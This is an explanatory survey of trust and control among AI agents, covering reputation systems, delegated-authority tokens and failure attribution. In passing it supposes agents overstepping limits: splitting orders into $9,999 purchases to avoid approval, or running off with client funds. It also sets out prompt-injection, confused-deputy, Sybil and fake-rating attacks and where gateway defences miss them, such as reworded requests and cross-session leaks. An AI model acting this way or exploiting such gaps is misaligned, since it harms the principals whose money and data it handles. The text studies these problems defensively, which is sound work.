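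Tomašev and colleagues suggest a portfolio of signed credentials as a remedy. Each credential is a named issuer's statement about one skill, such as translating legal documents. The digital signature lets a reader confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it. A buyer of custom parts can then ask for evidence of skill in making them.

Agents take longer to establish themselves when buyers keep a separate record for each category of job. If an agent needs 18 clean jobs before a buyer stops checking it, it would need 180 to reach that point in all ten of ten categories. A signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, so the buyer still has to know which issuers to believe.

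### Mutual praise and false identities

An agent can create its own issuers. Suppose C creates a fourth agent, D, and the two give all their trust to each other. A and B still pass some trust to C, but C and D pass none back, so after enough rounds C and D hold all of it.

Kamvar and colleagues' remedy is to choose a few agents as trusted in advance and return a fixed share of all trust, a, to them in every round:

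new t_j = (1 − a) × Σ_i c_ij × t_i + a × p_j,

where p_j is agent j's share of the advance trust. If A is the only agent trusted in advance and a is 0.2, C scores 0.22 without D. With D's help C scores 0.32, and the pair scores 0.58. So the remedy limits the ring but does not remove its advantage, because C and D still amplify whatever trust honest agents give them. If A and B had no positive balance with C, the pair would score zero.

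In simulations where 40% of peers formed a ring that sent only fake files, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Rings did better when some members sent good files, earned trust and passed it on to partners that sent fakes. Such a ring needed about 400 good uploads to get 5,000 fake files downloaded, while a ring whose members each mixed good files with fakes needed more than 1,000. EigenTrust also requires someone to choose which agents to trust in advance, and it fails if one of them joins a ring.

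Because software is easy to copy, C could create a thousand Ds. Douceur named this attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and proved how little can be done about it without a central authority. Suppose every newcomer has to solve a computational puzzle to show that it is a separate machine. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as 100 members. If the puzzles aren't all solved at the same time, the attacker can pass as any number of members, because it can use the same computer to solve them one after another.

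Vouching has similar problems. If five members are enough to admit a newcomer, five attackers can admit as many false identities as they like. If members test newcomers at different times, even a single weak attacker can get 20 identities past 100 honest members by showing a different identity to each group of five. Douceur concludes that a large system needs an authority to certify identities, one that everyone has to trust.

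ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected about 155,000 pieces of feedback from three blockchains between late January and mid-May 2026. The registry stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can rate it from another account. They flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same first source of funds.

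| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | Median cost of posting a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Some of the flagged reviewers are probably honest, since one platform may fund the accounts of many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also gave the same few scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks automated. At most 1.3% of the feedback on any of the blockchains came with evidence of a payment or a task.

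The registry summarizes an agent's ratings as a plain average and sets practically no limit on the size of a rating. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The standard warns against relying on unfiltered averages and leaves the filtering to outside services, but few exist yet. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money through false ratings. The sums at stake were small, with median payments of $0.70 per agent on Base.

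A more promising remedy is to limit how much trust can pass through each link between agents. In *AgentValve* (2026), every link has a finite capacity. If the only link from honest agents to a ring has a capacity of $50, a thousand false identities behind it can draw no more than $50 in total. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds similar ratings from 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. In simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on the choices of similar buyers. The drawback is that honest newcomers also have no link to the buyer and so get no rating.

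There is very little evidence on how language models use reputations. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and a single dishonest principal controlled some of the sellers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the dishonest ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers from three frontier models did not use this difference systematically. Even so, when nine of the twelve sellers were dishonest, those nine took only 10% to 17% of revenue. Buyers were also more reluctant to trade, making about 6 bids per round, compared with 10 when three sellers were dishonest. Each setting had only three runs.

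### Fresh names

Low scores would have hurt the dishonest sellers less if they could have returned under new names. EigenTrust gives newcomers a score of zero, so only an agent with a bad record can benefit from a new name. To give honest newcomers a chance, Kamvar and colleagues reserve 10% of choices for agents with a score of zero. An attacker can fill that pool with new names, cheating once under each before discarding it, so honest newcomers are hardly ever picked.

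Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible when players can easily change their names. In their model, players meet at random, either cooperate or cheat, and sometimes cheat by accident. Established players can protect themselves by putting newcomers on probation, during which a newcomer has to cooperate even though an established player may cheat it. Anyone who cheats and then changes name has to go through probation again. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where mistakes are rare, no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation.

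Probation still lowers the average payoff, because it also punishes newcomers who have done nothing wrong. If a fraction α of players leaves in each round, the average payoff falls short of full cooperation by α/(2 − α). The shortfall is about 0.5% when players stay for 100 rounds on average, but 11% when they stay for five. For agents that their operators replace every few jobs, it would be near the higher figure. In the purchasing chain, probation might mean that a new supplier gets paid only after the bearings have arrived and passed inspection.

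An entry fee also makes new names costly, without requiring anyone to mistreat newcomers who pay it. But Friedman and Resnick show that when some participants are much richer than others, a fee high enough to deter the rich from taking new names can keep the poor out.

A good reputation can also fail to discourage cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it more money to handle. Suppose the agent handles $100 a round, earns a $6 fee if it is honest, and could run off with $70. If it values income in the next round at 95% of income now, its future fees are worth 6/0.05, or $120, so it does better to stay honest. At 90% they are worth only $60, so it does better to take the $70 and start again (leaving aside the costs of good service and of a new start). The value of its future fees and the amount it could steal both grow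 with the amount it handles, so at 90% a better reputation makes cheating more tempting.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can reverse this, but it also makes honest work less profitable. Suppose locking up money costs 3% a round. With a deposit of 10% of the money handled, the agent still earns more by cheating ($60) than by working honestly ($57). With a 20% deposit, it earns more by working honestly ($54) than by cheating ($50). These results come from theory, not market data. A deposit also only works if someone can reliably decide whether the agent cheated.

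Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other participants can then judge the pseudonym by its record without learning whose it is. If AI agents used this scheme, one person's thousand agents would share a single record. Everyone has to trust the intermediary to issue only one identifier per person, and a cheat can still borrow other people's identities.

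### What an agent's record describes

An agent that keeps its name may not remain the same agent. Its operator can replace the model, rewrite the prompt or clear the memory. In ERC-8004, the file that describes an agent can change while its identifier stays the same, and the identifier is a token that the owner can transfer to someone else. An owner could therefore build a good record and sell the identifier, along with that record, to someone with a worse agent. Gatta and colleagues point out that the registry tracks a protocol identity but not the economic identity of whoever is behind it.

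Proposals for agent identifiers differ on what the identifier should be attached to. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a particular chat session. This helps to find the instance involved in an incident, but a session may end before it has built up much of a record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. An attached "agent card" can carry further information about the system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could link sub-agents to the agent that created them, so that splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces would not hide its origin.

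A reputation also has to be readable outside the system that recorded it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one domain, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. Without a global identifier, an agent's record may not carry over to another domain. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of the same agents on different blockchains.

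If every rating included the version of the model and prompt that did the work, a buyer could discount ratings of earlier versions. Suppose a sales agent has 198 successes and no failures, just enough for the buyer to skip checks when an error costs 200 times as much as a check. After a change of model, the buyer might count each old success as a tenth of a new one. The agent's estimated chance of success would drop from 0.995 to about 0.954, so the buyer would resume checks on large orders but not on small ones. However, the agent would lose part of its reputation with every update, which could discourage operators from making improvements or reporting them.

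The factor of a tenth is a guess. None of the studies above measured how well an agent's record under one model predicts its conduct under the next, and this probably depends on whether the change is a minor edit to the prompt or a switch to another company's model. If the operator doesn't announce the change, the buyer can notice it only through random checks like those that keep its own records current.

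Binding the identifier to a responsible person or company makes the record less sensitive to such changes. A sourcing company that tests its updates carefully should have fewer bad quotes across all its models, so the company's history is some evidence about an agent it released yesterday. That history is weaker evidence about any particular task, and a large company can hide one bad agent among many good ones. Binding also creates risks for the people behind the agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

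## Limits on delegated authority

An agent with a long, honest record can still do great damage if it holds more authority than its job requires. An attacker may hijack it, or it may make an ordinary mistake with a large budget. Delegating a task also passes on some authority, such as permission to read a file, spend money or commit the principal to a contract. The agent that receives the task may pass part of it, and part of the authority, to another agent, and the person who started the chain may never learn which agent did the work.

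### One delegation from grant to result

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework, without experiments, that covers a delegated task from start to finish and borrows from management research and computer security. In the purchasing example, suppose the manufacturer's procurement manager authorises the purchasing agent to buy 10,500 bearings for at most $50,000 by Friday.

The purchasing agent first divides up the work. Under contract-first decomposition, it may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and must otherwise split the task further. It can't delegate "Find the best supplier", but it can delegate "Return five written quotes for this part number, with delivery dates", because it can count the quotes and compare the part numbers. Some judgements are hard to verify even after splitting, such as whether a new supplier will still be in business in two years. The purchasing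 agent should probably refer those to a person.

The purchasing agent then chooses a delegate. Agents from several sourcing companies might bid for the search, and the purchasing agent weighs price, speed and privacy as well as reputation. It should also consider doing the job itself, since negotiation and verification can take more effort than a short, routine task with little at stake is worth.

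Next it delegates authority. The search agent needs permission to request quotes in the manufacturer's name but not to accept one. The payment agent needs permission to pay the chosen supplier but does not need to see the losing quotes.

While the work is under way, the purchasing agent can ask the search agent for progress reports, but it usually can't watch the agents that the search agent hires. If the search agent pays a translation agent to read German catalogues, the manufacturer has no contract with the translator, and the sourcing company may not want to reveal whom it uses. The framework addresses this with attestation, in which the search agent checks the translator's work, signs a short report on it and forwards the report with its own results. The purchasing agent then has to judge how well the search agent checks others, and the search agent has some reason to hide a bad subcontractor.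 Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted third party certify how the search agent monitors its subcontractors.

Finally, the purchasing agent verifies the quotes and accepts them, which releases the payment and closes the task. Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents, has no built-in step for verifying and accepting work. According to Tomašev and colleagues, A2A treats a task as complete once an agent marks it complete.

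How much oversight a step needs depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. If the search agent returns bad quotes, the purchasing agent can discard them and hire another searcher without asking anyone. But the purchasing agent should stop and call a person if something looks wrong with a payment, because the money may be impossible to recover.

That person can supervise only so many agents, a limit management researchers call the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues give no number, since it depends on the task and on how much error is acceptable. A rough calculation shows that it also depends on how often the agents ask questions. If each agent asks four questions an hour and the person needs three minutes to answer each one, five agents fill the whole hour. If each agent asks only once an hour, the same person can handle 20, but the agents will take more doubtful actions without asking.

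An order for 105,000 bearings, like the one that followed the misread sales chart, breaks no safety rule, so each agent in a chain might pass it on. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They want agents to step outside this zone and query requests that are permitted but doubtful in context. Because people who see constant queries start to approve them by reflex, the framework would let routine work pass and require more justification as uncertainty and stakes rise.

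Agents can also reassign jobs too often. Two barely qualified agents might pass a job back and forth, or one failure might trigger more new auctions than the market can handle. The proposed remedies are a waiting period before anyone can bid again, fees that rise with each reassignment, and reputations that change more slowly. An agent that abandons a job might also have to pay the extra cost of its replacement. All of these measures also slow down justified reassignments, so an urgent order might need an exception.

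### Why the length of a chain matters

If each handover in a chain has a 95% chance of going right, and every one has to go right, a chain of five succeeds 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. If a check after each handover catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the chance of a surviving error falls from 5% to 1% per handover, and the chain succeeds 0.99⁵ = 95% of the time.

| Handovers | Success without checks | Success if checks repair 80% of errors |
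|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

To succeed at least 90% of the time, a chain can have two handovers without checks and ten with them.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the checks introduce no errors of their own. Shared weaknesses could raise or lower the success rate. If all five agents fail on the same 5% of orders, the chain succeeds 95% of the time even without checks. But if the checkers catch only 40% of errors because they share the workers' weaknesses, the success rate with checks drops from 95% to 86%.

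A single check at the end that caught and repaired 80% of failed orders would also bring the success rate to about 95%. But repairing an order before payment means asking for another quote, while repairing it afterwards may mean a legal dispute with a supplier in another country. If a chain has few checks, they should therefore come just before the irreversible steps.

Contract-first decomposition splits a task to make it verifiable, but every split adds a handover. The same figures show that this is a risk unless someone then verifies the work. A single agent that gets a whole job right 85% of the time does better than five agents at 95% whose work nobody checks, but worse than the same five with checks.

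Real handovers also lose information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how an agent may give its sub-agent only a partial description of the task. The sub-agent may then call a tool with credentials that identify the software but not the person behind the request. If those credentials are broad, the last agent in the chain can have more power than that person meant to grant. Surapani and colleagues call this authority drift.

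### How a signed token narrows authority

Attenuation, the rule that a handover may only narrow authority, would prevent that drift. A token, which is a digitally signed record of what its holder may do, can enforce this rule. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents one such design, the Agent Identity Protocol. The person or system that starts the chain signs a first block with the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers, three by default. Each agent that delegates adds a block with tighter limits, the recipient's name and a reason, and signs it with its own key.

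The purchasing example might produce the following grants, the last of which breaks the rule.

| | Manager to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to payment agent | Payment agent to transfer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Request quotes, order bearings, pay for them | Pay invoice 381 | Pay invoices 381 and 382 |
| Spending limit | $50,000 | $42,000 | $45,000 |
| Further handovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
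| Expiry | Friday, 17:00 | Wednesday, 15:00 | Wednesday, 14:00 |
| Result | Valid | Valid, because every limit is tighter | Rejected, because it adds an invoice and raises the spending limit |

The payment agent had a limit of $42,000, so it could not give the transfer agent a limit of $45,000, even though that is below the manager's $50,000. Either violation would be enough for a rejection.

AgentCap, a system that Suresh and Gao describe in *AGENTCAP* (2026), puts the rule in symbols. Let a be the permitted action, r the resource it applies to, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers. A new token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

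a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Every chain must end because d falls at each handover. Each token is at most as broad as its parent, so the last agent can never hold more authority than the first. AgentCap fixes the action and the resource when it issues the original token, while the Agent Identity Protocol also lets a delegating agent shorten the list of actions.

The check runs outside the language model, at a gateway in front of the tool or bank account, so an agent cannot get past it by persuasion. AgentCap's gateway traces each token back to the original grant. At each handover, it confirms the signature, compares the limits with the parent's and checks that nobody has revoked the token. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a design for US government agencies in which each token also contains a hash of its parent. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters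 the original, so an agent cannot swap in a parent with looser limits without being detected.

In the Agent Identity Protocol, a spending limit applies to each token separately, not to the total across tokens. The purchasing agent, whose own limit is $50,000, could therefore issue two valid tokens for $42,000 each, which together would permit $84,000 of spending. Prakash leaves it to the surrounding software to add up what agents have spent. The agent that splits an order into purchases of $9,999 to avoid approval exploits the same kind of gap, so for money a running total matters at least as much as a ceiling.

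Revoking authority is harder. Suppose the manager learns that the search agent has been sending fraudulent quotes and withdraws the purchasing agent's authority. The payment agent's token may still look valid to a gateway that hasn't received the revocation. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation a critical and largely unsolved problem for tokens that agents can narrow without contacting the issuer. The first version of the Agent Identity Protocol mostly relies on tokens that expire within an hour.

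An agent that makes 100 calls a minute could make 6,000 before a one-hour token expires. South therefore suggests limiting the number of uses as well as the time. A payment token that works only once limits the damage to one payment, even if notice of a revocation spreads slowly. SentinelAgent varies the check with the risk. A high-risk tool requests approval from a central service on every call, agents with medium-risk tools check for revocation at fixed intervals, and low-risk actions are only audited later. Even immediate revocation stops only further action; it does not repair what the agent has already done.

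### How this differs from OAuth

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a user without learning the user's password. An extension called token exchange can record a chain of delegation, so that one token shows that the payment agent acted for the purchasing agent, which acted for the manager. But as Muruaga points out in *Bounded Agents* (2026), recording the chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. A token could name all three and still permit payments of $50,000.

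OAuth can support narrowing, as South explains, by letting an agent ask the server that issues tokens for a weaker one to give to its sub-agent. This keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but it adds a delay at each handover and requires a server that every party trusts. The manufacturer, the sourcing company and the payment company may not share one. Under the Agent Identity Protocol, an agent can narrow its own token offline and the recipient can verify the whole chain. This suits trade between firms better but makes revocation harder.

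Both kinds of token have fixed contents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation more like a contract whose conditions a system checks at each request. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network. If the agent moves elsewhere, its permission lapses without anyone revoking it. This requires a service to keep an up-to-date graph of who has delegated what to whom.

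Most tests of these designs show that the software enforces its own rules. Prakash tried to widen authority in 100 cases, and the Agent Identity Protocol rejected all of them. It also rejected six other attacks, each repeated 100 times. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six but missed handovers beyond the permitted depth and delegations without a stated reason. All six attacks targeted rules that Prakash had built in, so the results reveal little about attacks that nobody anticipated. The rule requiring a reason is also easy to satisfy, because it accepts any text that isn't blank. Still, many tools have far less protection. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, none of which had authentication.

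Suresh and Gao ran a more demanding test with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while instructions hidden in emails and documents are meant to hijack them. AgentCap cut the share of successful attacks from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4. Much of this protection has little to do with delegation. For example, AgentCap accepts the recipient of a payment only if a trusted source, such as the user's own request, supports it. In smaller tests of delegation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to escalate authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

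These tests did not involve delegation chains across real companies. Prakash ran everything on one machine, and Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work. The handovers from the manufacturer to the sourcing and payment companies therefore have the least evidence behind them.

### What narrowing cannot prevent

Attenuation limits an agent's actions but not its reasons for taking them. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains hidden text that requests a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent pays. This is known as the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Attenuation would have stopped this attack, because an agent with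 read-only authority cannot pass on permission to pay.

Limiting an agent to its task would not prevent fraud if the task already included payment. Suppose the purchasing agent may pay up to $42,000 for bearings and a fraudster sends a convincing invoice for $41,000. Paying it would be within the agent's limits on action, amount and time. AgentCap's check on the recipient might catch the fraud, but only if someone has specified which sources the system should trust. If the purchasing agent found the supplier through a search an hour earlier, there may be no trusted record to compare the invoice with.

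A system could also check whether each request fits the original purpose, but this requires interpreting language, while a scope check only compares lists and numbers. Patil used a small language model to judge whether a delegated task contradicted the original request. The model caught 1.7% of malicious requests before extra training and 88% after training on 190 government examples. But in a stress test, the purpose check caught only 3 of 23 carefully reworded malicious requests. SentinelAgent's other checks still limited which tools the agents could call and what kinds of output they could return, so a reworded request could do only what the token already allowed.

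Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. The purchasing agent may have good reasons to read a confidential price agreement with one supplier and to email another. But if it reads the agreement before sending the email, it can leak the first supplier's prices. A token that lists permitted actions one by one cannot prevent this.

Muruaga's design adds a list of forbidden combinations and keeps a history of what agents have done in the session. For example, if an agent has read a confidential document, the gateway blocks it from sending an external email, which it would normally be allowed to do. At each handover, the new agent receives only the permissions that both the delegating agent's scope and its own role allow, together with the forbidden combinations from both. An agent therefore never has more permissions or fewer prohibitions than the agent that delegated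 to it.

Muruaga tested the design on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. Muruaga assumed that the model obeyed every malicious instruction, so without limits every attack succeeded.

| Attack | Success without limits | Success with the full list | Success with one pair missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

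The full list of forbidden action pairs stopped all the data theft, because each theft needed two steps. Removing a single pair from the list let 40% of the thefts through, so the protection depends heavily on the people who write the list. Most of the direct-harm attacks succeeded, since each needed only one permitted action.

Attackers can also add steps. An agent might read a confidential document, copy its contents into an ordinary file and send that file to a colleague. Muruaga's system caught this with a rule that matched the three actions in sequence. It did not catch an agent that read the document in one session and sent it in another, because it starts a new history each session. The purchasing chain would have a similar weakness if each company kept its own history. The sourcing company's gateway might record one agent reading a document and the payment company's gateway might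 record another sending a message, but neither company's history would contain both actions.

Agents can also leak information without doing anything forbidden. A sales agent that learns the quantity, the deadline and the number of rival bidders can work out how badly the manufacturer needs the bearings, even though each fact seems harmless by itself. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on this kind of aggregation as one of the field's main unresolved gaps.

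### What the limits cost

Checking a token takes very little time. In Prakash's test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Agent Identity Protocol added 2.4 milliseconds to a delegation that took about 2.7 seconds. Suresh and Gao measured 0.15 milliseconds for a chain with three levels. Neither figure includes a call to a remote server or the wait for a person's approval, which could last minutes or hours.

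The larger drawback is that agents complete less legitimate work. Muruaga measured how many AgentDojo tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed with and without the limits. Completion fell by an average of 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. Under the stricter setting, completion fell most on banking tasks, from 69% to 50%. In Suresh and Gao's AgentDojo tests, AgentCap caused smaller drops on tasks without an attack, 3 points with GPT-4o and 7 with GPT-5.4, but the two studies used different models and settings.

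Some of the loss comes from conflicting rules. One of Suresh and Gao's own policies, for a customer-service system, included a permission to delete customers, but no agent could use it because its prerequisites conflicted with another rule. Their analysis tool can find such conflicts before deployment, but it cannot determine whether a rule that works as written is too strict for an unusual order.

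Expiry times involve a similar compromise. If the search agent's authority lasts 30 minutes and a supplier replies the next morning, the agent has to ask for authority again. If the authority lasts a week, it may remain valid for several days after the purchase. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying authority to the state of the task as well as to a time limit, so that permission to request quotes ends once the purchasing agent has accepted one.

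A limit on handovers also has drawbacks. If the search agent needs a specialist translator but has no handovers left, it has to do the translation itself, perhaps badly, or go back up the chain for new authority. Tomašev and colleagues propose deliberately building such stops into long chains, unless an agent in the chain accepts full liability for everything that happens further down.

If agents ask for authority too often, people stop reading the requests. Surapani and colleagues propose matching the level of approval to the risk. Agents could read low-risk data with a narrow token and a log, a server would check medium-risk actions, and a person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Approval in advance could reduce the number of requests further. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, a user signs an "intent mandate" that sets the conditions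 for a purchase. The procurement manager might sign one for 10,500 bearings of a given type at no more than $4.20 each, delivered by the 20th. The purchasing agent can complete any purchase that meets the conditions, but has to ask the manager about a quote of $4.25, even if it comes from a much better supplier.

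## Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

A purchase can go wrong even if every agent stays within its authority. Someone then has to work out which agent made the mistake and at which step, a task known as attribution. If they blame the wrong agent, they will change an agent that was working and leave the fault in place.

### What the record has to contain

A useful record shows which agent took each step, on whose instruction, on what information and with what effect. Many logs contain only the messages that agents sent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents *TraceElephant*, a benchmark built from complete records. These also contain everything each agent received, including the task, other agents' messages and any context the system added. For each tool call, they show the inputs, the result and whether the call worked. They also describe how the agents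 were configured and connected.

Chen and colleagues re-examined 184 failed runs in Who&When, an earlier benchmark that stores only outputs, not inputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably find the fault without the inputs.

Summaries cause a similar loss. If the search agent logs only "asked three suppliers for bearings", nobody can tell later whether it asked for the right type. Company boundaries make this worse. The manufacturer can log what it sent to the sourcing company and what came back, but not what the search agent told its translator. The signed tokens described earlier would show who had authorised whom, but not what each agent knew when it acted.

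Methods for tracing failures depend on the links between agents' records. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) presents one of the most accurate methods, which works backwards from the final result by following handovers and the figures and identifiers that recur in different agents' messages. If one company's log ends at a handover and another's begins there, the failure can't be traced across the handover unless both logs identify the message in the same way.

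### The decisive error

Most research on attribution looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let τ_t be the run that results when someone corrects the action at step t and the agents continue from there. For a failed run, the decisive error is at step

t* = min { t : Z(τ_t) = 1 }.

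Suppose the manufacturer needs 10,500 sealed bearings, which keep dust out, and receives 10,500 open ones. Three agents took part.

| Step | Agent | Information it had | What it did | Would correcting this step alone have saved the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchasing | The manager's order for sealed bearings | Asked the search agent for quotes for sealed bearings | There was nothing to correct |
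| 2 | Search | The request for sealed bearings | Asked suppliers for "bearings" | Yes |
| 3 | Search | Several quotes, the cheapest for open bearings at $2.90 | Passed on the cheapest as "bearings, $2.90 each" | Yes |
| 4 | Price-checking | The quote, and past invoices for sealed bearings at $4.10 | Reported a saving of 29% and no problems | Yes |
| 5 | Purchasing | The quote and the price report | Placed the order without asking about the type | Yes |

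Four of the five steps pass the test. The earliest is step 2, so the search agent made the decisive error. If the log held only outputs and step 1 read "please get quotes for the attached order", a reader could not tell whether the attachment had mentioned seals. The fault might then lie with either the manufacturer's agent at step 1 or the sourcing company's agent at step 2.

The decisive error is often not the most conspicuous one. In this example, the suspiciously low price at step 4 looks more like a mistake than the missing word at step 2. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one of their cases, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It spent the later steps trying to recover, and those attempts can look more like failures than the click itself.

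Chen and colleagues depart from the earliest-step rule when a later agent has an explicit duty to catch the mistake. They place the failure at the missed check, because the run could still have recovered until that point. If the price-checking agent's instructions had included confirming the part, they would place the failure at step 4. A company would want to know both where the error entered and where the safeguard failed, but a benchmark accepts only one answer, so part of any method's score depends on the rule the benchmark's annotators followed.

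Chance also complicates the test, because agents rarely act exactly the same way twice. To label failed runs automatically, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, had a language model propose a correction at each step in turn. They reran the system after each correction and attributed the failure to the first step whose correction led to success. Suppose a rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, even if the correction changed nothing important. If five harmless steps come before the real error, the chance that one of them is wrongly identified as the error is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Several reruns per step would show whether a correction raises the success rate, but would take several times as much compute.

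### How often automatic methods find it

Most of this research started from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. According to Luo and colleagues, 126 runs come from automatically assembled teams and average about 9 steps, while 58 come from a hand-designed system and average 52. The best early scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

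Zhang and colleagues then produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, partly by the rerun method and partly by corrupting one step in a successful run. They used these to train a small, 8-billion-parameter model. On Who&When, without the task's correct answer, it found the right agent in 64% of both the short and the long runs. It found the right step in 37% of the short runs and 21% of the long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, did about as well on steps, with 39% and 19%. Despite these errors, when Zhang and colleagues fed the small model's diagnoses back to three existing agent systems, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

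TraceElephant followed in April 2026 with 220 failed runs from three systems. A tracing agent that could search the complete record identified the responsible agent in 66% of runs and the step in 30%. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, these scores fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the tracer rerun the system to check its guesses raised the step score to 33%. In all these tests, the tracer was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, even with reruns, it found the step in only 28% of runs.

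Human labelling is slow, so *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) built a much larger set of 12,326 failed runs by injecting errors. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then introduces an error, so its position is known.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a step score of 91% on the text runs in Who&When Pro. The method feeds the record of a run to an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and trains a small network to recognise decisive errors from the model's internal activity. The method predicts only the step. On runs whose errors arose naturally, the same approach scored only 45% on the short runs in Who&When, 33% on the long ones, and 36% and 27% on two parts of TraceElephant.

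Luo and colleagues achieved the highest scores on the full Who&When dataset in November 2026. Their method, CoLFA, found the right step in 46.7% of runs with GLM-5.3-Flash as the underlying model, and the right agent in 69.6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Recent frontier models seem to do about as well without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked several of them which agent and step caused each failure. Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 51% of short runs and 36% of long ones, and the right agent in 67% of short runs and 82% of long ones. The comparison is rough because these percentages suggest a test on only about half of Who&When.

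Failures are harder to trace in longer runs. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step 23.6% of the time and came within five steps 36% of the time.

The agent scores overstate how well models trace failures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, identified the right agent in 50% of the long runs in Who&When but the right step in only 3%. One agent probably takes many of the steps in those runs, so a vague guess is often right about the agent.

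When errors are natural, even the best methods therefore miss the decisive step more often than they find it. They are more useful for producing a shortlist, because checking a few steps is much less work than reading the whole record. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that ranks all the steps, and applied it to 126 natural failures. The top-ranked step was the right one in 37% of cases, but the right step was among the top three in 78%.

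### Injected errors are easier to find

The scores on injected errors are far higher than on natural ones.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Origin of the errors | Highest agent score | Highest step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Natural | 69.6% | 46.7% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 6,257 | Injected | 85.1% | 91.4% |

The agent and step scores in the same row may come from different methods. In the last row, the agent score covers only multi-agent systems, while the step score also covers single-agent systems.

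Part of the gap comes from run length and the amount of training data rather than from how the errors arose. The text runs in Who&When Pro average about 6 steps, against 27 in TraceElephant, so there are fewer candidates for the faulty step. Who&When Pro also has thousands of runs to train on, instead of a couple of hundred.

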